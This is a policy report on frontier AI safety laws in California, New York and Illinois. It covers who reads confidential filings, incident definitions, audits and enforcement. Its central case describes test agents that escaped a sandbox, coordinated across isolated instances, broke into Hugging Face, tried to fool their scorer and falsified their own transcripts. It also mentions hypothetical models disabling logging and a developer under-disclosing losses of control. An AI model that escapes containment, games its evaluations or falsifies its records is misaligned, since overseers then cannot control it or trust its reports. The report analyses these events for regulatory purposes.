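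Chen's appointment is a residency, and the council did not describe it as one of the two positions in the budget. One good hire can easily improve an office this small, and the office could lose a lot if he left. Chen co-wrote Carnegie's November report on SB 53. Another of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

The Department of Justice has more people, but its work is slow. In the same budget, it asked for two lawyers and a legal secretary to pursue illegal online gambling, and expected them to handle one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years. At that rate, eight positions could support three to five lawsuits over SB 53 at a time. A case about a misleading summary might not end until the developer had released several more generations of models.

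### A complaint from public documents

The first prominent complaint under SB 53 came from the Midas Project, a watchdog group outside the government. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability "high" under its published safety framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required additional safeguards against the model acting deceptively or evading control, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

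OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. In its view, the evidence did not show that GPT-5.3-Codex could do so.

The dispute was partly about what OpenAI had promised, which outsiders could assess nearly as well as officials could. Without a subpoena or state funding, outsiders could compare the framework with the company's report on the new model and give the attorney general a specific theory of how OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI also had to explain its interpretation in public, so other experts could judge whether it was convincing.

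Outsiders could not have made the same complaint about a model that OpenAI used only internally. They would still have had the framework, but the company's account of what it did would have been in a summary that only a few state employees could read. Nobody else outside the company could have caught a discrepancy between the two.

Public documents have limits too. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's conduct with its promises, but it could not test whether the model was dangerous or examine the evidence behind OpenAI's judgement about the model's independence. Enforcing a company's own promises also gives the company a reason to promise less. Under SB 53, a developer can replace an inconvenient commitment with a vaguer one if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The change may embarrass the company, but the law sets no minimum standard for the new version.

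### Trust but verify

California's experts called their approach "trust but verify". Bommasani and colleagues wanted policymakers to reduce serious risks without holding back useful innovation. In November 2026 Singer and colleagues explained how the approach should work under SB 53. Developers have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims, and legislators use the evidence to write later rules.

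This is a reasonable way to start regulating a technology that officials do not yet understand well. A detailed safety standard written in 2023 would probably have missed many of the problems that developers now face with AI agents. Requiring companies to write down their practices places little burden on them and makes it harder for them to claim later that they never considered a risk. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws, so California's experience could be useful elsewhere.

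But this reasoning doesn't fit the quarterly summaries well, because legislators can only learn from evidence they see, and SB 53 provides no clear way for a summary to reach them. The annual report will include combined figures about incidents but nothing about internal risks. If every developer told the emergency office that its models had begun trying to avoid monitoring, the Legislature might not find out. A short section in the annual report could fix this without naming any company.

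Verification is the other weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. The group said enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, so transparency alone would not be enough. It also quoted Newsom's view that the bill "does a little, not enough."

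The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint suggests that outside scrutiny can do more than this criticism implies when the documents are public. But the criticism is, if anything, too mild for the summaries, which journalists cannot read and the attorney general may not see. That leaves whistleblowers, who take a considerable personal risk even with legal protection and must know both what the company found and what it told the state.

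Singer and colleagues, who support SB 53, say California must still strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure the state hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that can automate its own development. In September 2026, Newsom used *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) to ask officials to study independent verification of the risk assessments that developers file. In November they recommended mandatory independent testing, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

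## The Hugging Face break-in as a test of the reporting laws

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and California's reporting law had been in force for six months, but the state's emergency office decided that the break-in fell below the law's threshold. California had to get its information in other ways, and got most of it after OpenAI had publicly announced the incident.

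### How the agents got out

OpenAI was testing how well agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could hack. It switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks and placed the agents in a sandbox, an isolated test environment with no internet access. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet, and entered Hugging Face's systems using stolen credentials.

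OpenAI later let outside researchers study the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they looked for ways to trick the automated scorer into passing them. The researchers concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The attack injured nobody. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

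### Who learned what, and when

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May.

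| Date in 2026 | Who learned | What they learned | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI | Some agents were behaving irregularly | Its own staff or systems |
| Mid-July | Hugging Face | An AI agent had broken in | Its own investigation |
| July 16 | The public | Hugging Face had suffered a breach by an unknown attacker | Hugging Face |
| By July 21 | OpenAI | The attackers were its own agents | Hugging Face, by OpenAI's account |
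| July 21 | The public | OpenAI's models were responsible | OpenAI |
| August 26 | The public | How the agents had worked together | OpenAI and the outside researchers |
| By November 16 | California's attorney general | OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times | OpenAI, under investigation |

It isn't clear when California's officials first heard about the break-in. An OpenAI spokesperson said in July that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, but didn't name them. Rob Bonta, the attorney general, later said his office had been involved "since the start". Some officials may therefore have had early information, but through informal contact.

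A duty to report would not have done much to inform regulators sooner. OpenAI could not report an attack it had not noticed, and California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it. If OpenAI discovered this one on July 21, it could have filed as late as August 5, more than two weeks after its public announcement. The filing could also have been very short. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis for the Institute for Law and AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) note that the state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary.

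### Four kinds of critical safety incident

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which covers any event that fits at least one of four categories.

The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury. Nobody has reported that the agents took or changed OpenAI's weights, and nobody was hurt.

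The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The losses at Hugging Face were far below the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

The third category, loss of control of a model, describes the July events well, except that it too requires death or bodily injury. An escaped agent that caused one minor injury would be reportable, but one that copied every private file on Hugging Face without hurting anyone would not be, unless the damage passed $1 billion or the agent's conduct fitted the last category.

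That category requires no harm, but the model must use deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, but public accounts did not yet show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence is stronger now. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete the records of their own actions, and had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a scorer rather than the monitoring that keeps a model under control.

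Commentators disagree about the exception for evaluations. KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, so that it does not cover this test, which OpenAI had designed to measure hacking rather than to see whether the models would deceive the company. Their reading fits the wording better.

They considered the condition about catastrophic risk the hardest to meet. The law doesn't specify how large an increase in risk is "material", and almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes a disaster somewhat more likely. The break-in caused limited losses, which are far less serious than mass casualties. But hundreds of agents attacked an outside company for about two and a half days before their developer knew, which is fairly good evidence that a more damaging attack could start the same way.

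The Governor's Office of Emergency Services took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was never meant to "make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is sensible for ordinary data theft, which has little to do with the dangers of frontier models, but less convincing for an attack that a developer's own models carried out.

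Snow also spoke 16 days before the outside researchers published their evidence about falsified transcripts. The timing illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the definition. Officials often need the details in a report to know whether a model has deceived its developer, but the developer has to report only if the deception has already been established.

### Did OpenAI have to tell the EU?

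European rules cover more incidents. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days, even if nobody is hurt.

The duty to report serious incidents already existed in July, although the European AI Office could not enforce it until about three weeks after the attack. The duty may not have covered this incident, because the AI Act has an exemption for testing before a model goes on the market. That exemption would be a better defence for the unreleased model than for any model OpenAI was already selling in Europe.

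No court or regulator has publicly settled the matter, but OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU, according to Euractiv. The company may have thought the law required a report, or it may have wanted to stay on good terms with its new regulator. EU officials now have a formal incident report about a Californian company, although California's emergency office reads the state's own law as not requiring one.

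### What the confidential summaries could have shown

The quarterly summaries of risks from internal use were California's best chance of a warning. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had left the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. If the company had described the irregular activity in May in a summary, an official could have asked how the agents got out and whether staff planned larger tests with the filters off.

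There are several reasons to doubt that this would have happened. SB 53 requires a company to summarize its risk assessments, but not to list things that went wrong. A company also cannot report a warning sign it missed. The summary for the second quarter might have arrived in July, either days before the attack or after it. Officials who read it could only have asked OpenAI to be careful.

No public record shows that OpenAI's summaries mentioned escaping agents, or that anyone in the state government acted on any of the summaries. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." If the chair of a committee that worked on the law can't tell, the public probably can't either. Arnold and Llerena criticise the limits on sharing these assessments, which may be more useful to federal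 security officials than to the state agency that receives them.

### The attorney general's investigation

State attorneys general could act without an incident report. In early August, 15 of them, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, told OpenAI to preserve everything connected with the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Such a letter makes deleting records much riskier for the company, though it gives the attorneys general no new information.

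Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. He had approved OpenAI's corporate restructuring a year earlier under an agreement that included security commitments, according to Politico, as cited in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He served a subpoena on September 30 and announced it the next day in the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). By then, 81 days had passed since the attack began.

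Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, accusing it of misleading the public about its safeguards and of creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a whole community shares. Neither claim requires him to show that the break-in was a critical safety incident. He wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. Those orders probably matter more than the penalties he also seeks, which are $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The penalty could be enormous if the court counted every customer who read a misleading statement.

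According to Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had publicly disclosed 27 such cases. That is at most about a third of them.

Bonta, the California Attorney General, says he has received little else. He says OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". This is one side's account. If the process began with the September subpoena, it was less than seven weeks old, and companies often negotiate over a subpoena before they hand over much.

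OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company had said on September 30 that it had notified 100 outside organisations about harmful or unauthorised activity by its models.

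Like the FTC's demands, a state subpoena can obtain emails, logs and drafts that no company would put in a routine filing. But officials must first suspect something, and in this case they began investigating only after the damage was done. A routine filing arrives whether or not anyone is suspicious, and officials can compare it with the previous one or with a rival's, but the company decides what to include.

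Regular counts and the power to demand records work better together. If SB 53 had required developers to report every quarter how often they had lost control of an agent, officials might have seen OpenAI's number rising before July. They could then have demanded the records of particular cases. A bare count would reveal no trade secret and take very little time to read.

### Three researchers and their terms

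OpenAI gave much more to three outside researchers than Bonta says it gave the state. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, the nonprofit evaluator, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and received more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the researchers back twice, first to answer their questions about how it had assembled the data and then to fill gaps they had pointed out. A regulator checking a safety filing would want the same kind of exchange.

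The researchers also corrected the first public accounts of the attack. OpenAI and Hugging Face had described it as an attempt to get the answers to a test, but in the transcripts the agents appeared to focus more on how the scorer worked. This matters for the fourth category of critical safety incident, because trying to fool a scorer is closer to deceiving the developer than stealing answers is.

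OpenAI chose the period the researchers could study, June 26 to July 13. The terms excluded earlier incidents during training, a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and repairs. Mission Local reports that the researchers also agreed not to examine how well the relevant safeguards had worked. So they could explain what the agents did, but not what managers had known since May or why testing continued, which Bonta most needs to establish.

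OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms. The researchers wrote that the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, which they used for the analysis. They stood by their findings but acknowledged that they did not want to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this had influenced some of their editing decisions. This admission makes the report more credible, but the influence it describes shows why a government should not rely on investigators who need the company's invitation.

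According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a thorough investigation would require the ability to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

By early October OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that one of them confirmed serving as the company's contact for METR and Redwood during the review of the break-in. OpenAI said the employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken its trust.

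Companies need rules about confidential material, and outsiders can't judge the dismissals without knowing what the employees shared. Still, employees who deal with evaluators will probably now be more cautious about what they share. SB 53's whistleblower protections may not help them, because they do not mention reports to outside evaluators.

### Proposals for a stronger law

On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law that would force AI companies to disclose attacks by their agents. On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it began supporting only after Governor Newsom signed it. The company wanted stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development and wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

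OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly qualify. The agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems would not, because no other organisation was the target. Their takeover of a dormant German wiki probably would not either, unless it put confidential information at risk. Knowing about either of these excluded incidents could help officials anticipate a worse one.

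Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, objected that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepted that the safeguards might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Legislators could address much of his objection by applying the new duties only to companies above SB 53's existing $500 million revenue threshold.

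In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the stricter bill he had vetoed in 2024, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported. He also asked experts to explore how companies and the state could make sure someone can shut down a dangerous model.

The state published the resulting recommendations on November 18, two days after Bonta sued. Under them, California would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies instead of leaving each to write its own. Companies would have to report more kinds of incidents and maintain tested procedures for containing and shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could limit the use of AI to develop more powerful AI, according to the Governor of California.

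Wider reporting and baseline standards would most directly address the weaknesses that the break-in exposed. A standard for sandboxes, for example, could require a developer to watch a test as it runs and stop it when an agent reaches the internet. Emergency shutdown powers would have been less useful in July, because the attack was over before OpenAI or the state knew that the company's agents were responsible. Such powers could matter more in a longer incident, but only if companies detect it quickly and the emergency office, which has money for two positions under SB 53, has someone available who can judge whether a shutdown is justified.

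## Frontier AI oversight in New York and Illinois

On January 1, 2027, New York and Illinois will join California in collecting confidential safety filings from frontier developers. Their legislators copied much of California's law, including its definition of a critical safety incident. In New York, developers will file with a financial regulator, which can charge them for its costs and write new reporting rules. In Illinois, they will file with an emergency agency, as in California, but the largest developers will also have to hire outside auditors from 2028.

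### What New York requires

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the Act closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

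The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates the state's banks and insurers. A developer with revenue above $500 million must register with the office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. It must name its main owners and the people who will answer officials' questions, and renew the registration every two years. Registration resembles a licence, but the Act lists no grounds on which the office could refuse it.

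Every three months, large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company can propose a different schedule, but the office must agree to it, whereas in California the company chooses.

New York requires all frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. California allows 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in by about July 24 under New York's deadline, instead of August 5 under California's, but only if the break-in had met the shared definition of a critical safety incident.

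The New York office's power to make rules could matter more than the deadlines. The Act lets it consider additional reporting requirements, such as more information after an incident. Arnold and Llerena argue that regulators need this flexibility because nobody yet knows which incidents will be most informative. They also warn that if a company has to report only the risk assessments it chooses to make, it has a reason to make fewer. The office could try to address both problems by requiring a quarterly count of the times a developer lost control of an agent. A developer might sue, arguing that the office was rewriting the legislature's definition of an incident, but the Act gives the office a reasonable case.

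New York's legislators also avoided one of California's mistakes. The office may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the attorney general, who enforces the Act. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. The office can impose its own penalties only for registration failures and unpaid charges. Its fine for failing to register is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is negligible for a frontier developer.

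### What a financial regulator brings

DFS can recover the full cost of the AI office from large developers. Suppose the office employed 20 people at $200,000 each, including overheads, and eight companies split the $4 million bill equally. Each would pay $500,000, or 0.1 percent of the smallest covered company's revenue. The charge should put less pressure on officials to hurry than the fees drug companies pay the FDA, because drug companies get review deadlines in return and developers get nothing similar from New York.

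The department also has experience handling confidential files and punishing companies that hide problems. Since 2017 it has required licensed financial companies to protect their computer systems, report serious breaches within 72 hours and certify each year that they comply. In 2020 its examiners found that a mortgage lender, Residential Mortgage Services, had never reported an email breach from the year before. The company had not checked whether the intruder could see borrowers' personal data. It paid a $1.5 million penalty in 2021.

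That case shows what an experienced regulator can do about a missing report, but the department relied on its right to examine the lender's records. The RAISE Act gives the AI office no such right over developers. The office can question a company's named contact, but the Act does not expressly require the company to hand over logs or test results in reply. DFS therefore has examiners for the job but lacks the legal power that makes them most useful.

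Another advantage is that DFS supervises some of the most likely victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack. In September 2026 it told banks and insurers that the launch of a powerful new model could be a reason to update their cyber risk assessments, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. If a confidential filing described a new kind of attack, the department could warn banks in general terms and then ask how they had responded.

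### Who will read the filings in New York

The same department was short of bank examiners when Signature Bank failed, and AI specialists are harder to hire. An experienced examiner would probably notice a late filing or a sentence changed since the previous quarter. But it takes a specialist to notice that a company tested a new filter only on old prompts, as in the hypothetical water plant test.

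DFS has built up new expertise before. Its head, Kaitlin Asrow, previously ran its regulation of virtual currency companies and reportedly built one of the world's largest teams for that work (Orrick, 2025). But the AI office has had little time to do the same. The RAISE team is part of the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, a wider technology regulator that Hochul proposed in January 2026. The new office got its first full-time employee only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

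The New York State Department of Financial Services had advertised two management jobs on the RAISE team in August, each paying between $127,507 and $160,911. *Assistant Director for Policy, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)* (2026) asked for ten years of relevant experience, including three in roles involving AI, and said the new manager would oversee "AI experts and policy staff". The second job involved running systems and budgets and overseeing contractors. Neither notice asked for experience in testing models. That may be reasonable for managers, but it makes the hiring of the experts below them more important.

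The Act sets no budget or headcount for the office, and the state does not appear to have published either. According to the Public Employees Federation's *DFS FY26 Narrative* (2025), the governor's 2025–26 budget proposed 1,441 staff and $471 million for DFS as a whole. The department expected to lose 194 people, about 13 percent of its workforce, through ordinary turnover, so it will have to retain AI specialists as well as recruit them.

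The office opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act a week later. New York will have a place to send filings and lawyers to act on them when the Act takes effect. It is less clear whether it will have enough people who can recognize problems and alert the lawyers.

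### Audits in Illinois

Illinois's law, SB 315, passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. Developers will send their filings to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Incident reports also go directly to the state's attorney general. The deadlines for reporting incidents and the maximum penalties match New York's. The law also requires large developers to pay for running the scheme.

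Illinois's main addition is the annual audit. Neither California nor New York requires one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York originally passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiation and heavy industry influence.

The auditor must have access to experts in the safety of frontier models and no financial interest in the developer. The developer pays the auditor but cannot make the fee depend on the result. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read this material at the developer's premises and take no notes.

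An Illinois auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass its audit and still release a dangerous model. But the auditor could catch a company that skips a promised test or describes its results misleadingly. California and New York have nobody whose regular job is to look for that.

The Act gives state officials no right to obtain an unredacted audit report. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the same copy to the state. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it to protect trade secrets or security. The Act exempts unredacted reports from public records requests, even though developers need not supply them. A developer could supply one voluntarily, but legislators could have made much better use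 of the auditors by requiring it.

The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. The Act sets no later date for the quarterly summaries, so the emergency agency will probably receive some before anyone audits them. The Act requires the auditors, but not the agency, to have technical expertise.

### The same summary in two states

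Suppose the developer from the earlier California example sends the same summary to New York and Illinois in April 2028. The summary mentions "a small number of anomalies" but omits that a model twice tried to switch off the company's logging.

| | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the summary? | The AI office at DFS | The emergency agency |
| Who else in government may read it? | Any government body the office chooses | Apparently the attorney general; the Act mentions no others |
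| May the recipient demand the full assessment? | No, though it could try to write a rule requiring more | No |
| Does an outside auditor check it? | No | Yes, once a year |
| Can the public request it? | No | No |
| May the state's annual report discuss it? | Yes, in general terms, from January 2028 | Yes, in general terms, from January 2029 |

In New York, an official could call the company to ask what the anomalies were. If the answer was vague, she could send the summary to the attorney general or ask the federal testing centre whether it had seen similar behaviour. The attorney general could subpoena the assessment under the state's fraud laws, but would need some reason to suspect fraud. The office could also write a rule requiring future summaries to describe every attempt to disable monitoring. The rule would take months and not reveal what happened in this case, but it would apply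 to every large developer.

An official in Illinois could ask the same question but would have fewer places to send the summary. The Act lets her pass on incident reports but does not mention summaries, the same gap as in California. Her best hope would be the auditor, who could read the full assessment, find the two attempts, and judge whether "a small number of anomalies" was misleading. But the auditor might not do this until months later, and the developer could redact the relevant passage on security grounds before officials saw it.

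New York and Illinois each have part of what the other lacks, so cooperation would help. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential reports over a platform that financial regulators already use. New York's law allows this. Illinois could receive a summary from New York, but Illinois officials may not feel free to send one back.

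### State laws and federal preemption

Opponents of state regulation want Congress to pass a single national law that would preempt, or override, the state ones. They usually complain that companies will face different rules in each state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". The complaint has limited force against these three laws because they share definitions and a revenue threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine considers them a de facto national standard, although companies must still deal with three agencies and Illinois's audits.

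Expertise is a better argument for federal control. Arnold and Llerena say that states will often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to handle national security risks, and that the federal government will take the lead when serious risks appear. Three states competing for the same few specialists may also each end up with a weak team. A federal regulator could hire one stronger team and give it access to classified intelligence about who might misuse a model.

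The states reply that they are filling a gap. The Daily Herald reported that Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, compared it to the safeguards that governments built for cars, electricity and air travel. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that the three states have in effect created a national framework without federal action. Singer and colleagues add that California's experience can give Congress evidence for a later federal law.

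The approach also has some support on the right. In October 2026, the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, published *Regulating the Frontier*, John Bailey's assessment of the three laws. It calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That endorses disclosure, which is easier to defend than the states' ability to check what companies disclose.

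The strong case for a federal regulator does not justify overriding the states before one exists. Federal testing is voluntary, and the FTC's subpoenas are part of a temporary investigation. If Congress cancelled the state laws without replacing them, no American government would have a legal right to regular safety filings from frontier developers.

In December 2025, President Trump tried to restrain the states with an executive order that put federal broadband funding at risk for those that did not comply, according to Government Technology. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Congress could override the state laws, but does not appear to have done so by early December 2026. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. New York still requires large developers to register by January 1, despite the threat to its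 broadband funding.

Both new laws could let developers follow a federal standard instead. New York's office may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard at least as strict as its own, as long as developers send it copies of their reports. Illinois would accept a federal standard in place of its whole Act, but only if that standard also required independent audits. The federal task force's instruction to report incidents immediately would probably not qualify in either state because it does not define an incident.

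## Fees, pay, outside verifiers and publication as ways to add capacity

New York and Illinois can charge large developers for the cost of oversight, so they should be able to afford more staff than the two positions California funded at its emergency office. But few people can judge a frontier safety filing, and developers want to hire them too. Governments can also use AI to help read filings, publish enough for outsiders to notice what officials miss, or have outside organisations check companies' claims.

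### What a full regulator would cost

In December 2025 Alexander Oldham filed a ballot initiative to create a California AI Safety Commission. Its seven members and their staff would have registered frontier companies, reviewed each company's safety plan every year, and sometimes delayed increases in a model's abilities. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislators on the budget, and the state's finance department estimated that the commission would probably cost "tens of millions of dollars annually".

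The estimate does not include staff numbers. If the commission had spent $30 million a year, two-thirds of it on staff, it could have employed 80 people at $250,000 each including overheads, or 40 at $500,000. The emergency office gets $618,000 a year for SB 53. The commission's estimate also covers investigations, audits, emergency orders and legal disputes, so it is a rough price for all five steps of using a filing, not only for reading it.

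Companies would have paid registration fees and an annual charge, usually up to 0.5 percent of their California revenue. One company with $6 billion in California revenue could have covered the whole $30 million. But a regulator that gets most of its budget from a few companies has reason to worry about losing them, and the Legislative Analyst's Office noted that companies might change their investments in California in response to the measure. Penalties would have gone into the same fund, so the commission might also have been tempted to fine companies when it was short of money. Legislators could avoid that by sending penalties to the state's general budget.

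Oldham needed 546,651 signatures to put the initiative on the ballot and could start collecting them on February 5, 2026, but it was withdrawn three weeks later, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*.

### Paying enough to hire specialists

In December 2025 OpenAI advertised a job leading its preparations for catastrophic risks, at $555,000 a year plus shares. New York offered at most $160,911 for a manager on its AI safety team. The jobs differ in seniority but require some of the same knowledge. Even without the shares, OpenAI's salary is more than three times New York's maximum.

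A regulator probably doesn't have to match that. The British institute has recruited its technical staff at far lower salaries, but its success doesn't show how much pay mattered. An office that offered the same salaries for reading short summaries, without the chance to test unreleased models, might attract far fewer good applicants.

The main objection to special pay is that it costs a lot and may not keep people for long. Colleagues on ordinary salaries may also resent it. Higher pay does not remove the conflict of interest for an official who hopes to work for a developer later. Temporary posts, such as the residency that brought Michael Chen to California's emergency office, bring in expertise more cheaply, but agencies that use them must keep finding replacements.

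### California's two laws on outside verifiers

An independent verifier is an organisation, separate from both the developer and the regulator, that checks a developer's safety claims. Several governments could rely on the same verifier instead of each hiring its own specialists. On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws meant to help such organisations develop.

The first, SB 813, requires California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise and is independent of the companies it assesses. It must also set procedures for suspending a verifier, taking into account problems such as misleading audit reports and poor cybersecurity.

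No developer has to hire one of these verifiers. A developer that does may pay market rates, but the verifier cannot accept a fee that depends on its findings. Each verifier must send the agency and the Legislature an annual report on its methods and on any changes in its funding that affect its independence. The report doesn't have to include the verifier's findings about any company. SB 813 will therefore help an official who doubts a developer's quarterly risk summary only if the developer has chosen to hire a verifier and share the results.

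Earlier drafts gave developers more reason to take part. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the attorney general would have approved private certifiers, and developers would have had some legal protection if a certified model hurt someone. A later draft replaced this plan with a seven-member state commission that would write safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have all the expertise required, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026). In August, legislators removed the commission and the standards. BSA, a software industry group that opposes third-party audits, welcomed the change. Dropping the legal protection was probably wise, because a lenient certifier could have shielded a careless company. But legislators added little else to make developers hire verifiers.

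The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor must keep its own evidence for ten years and list any important evidence it could not get, which would help a reader spot an audit that the company had restricted. However, the law requires the auditor to give its report only to the company, not to the state.

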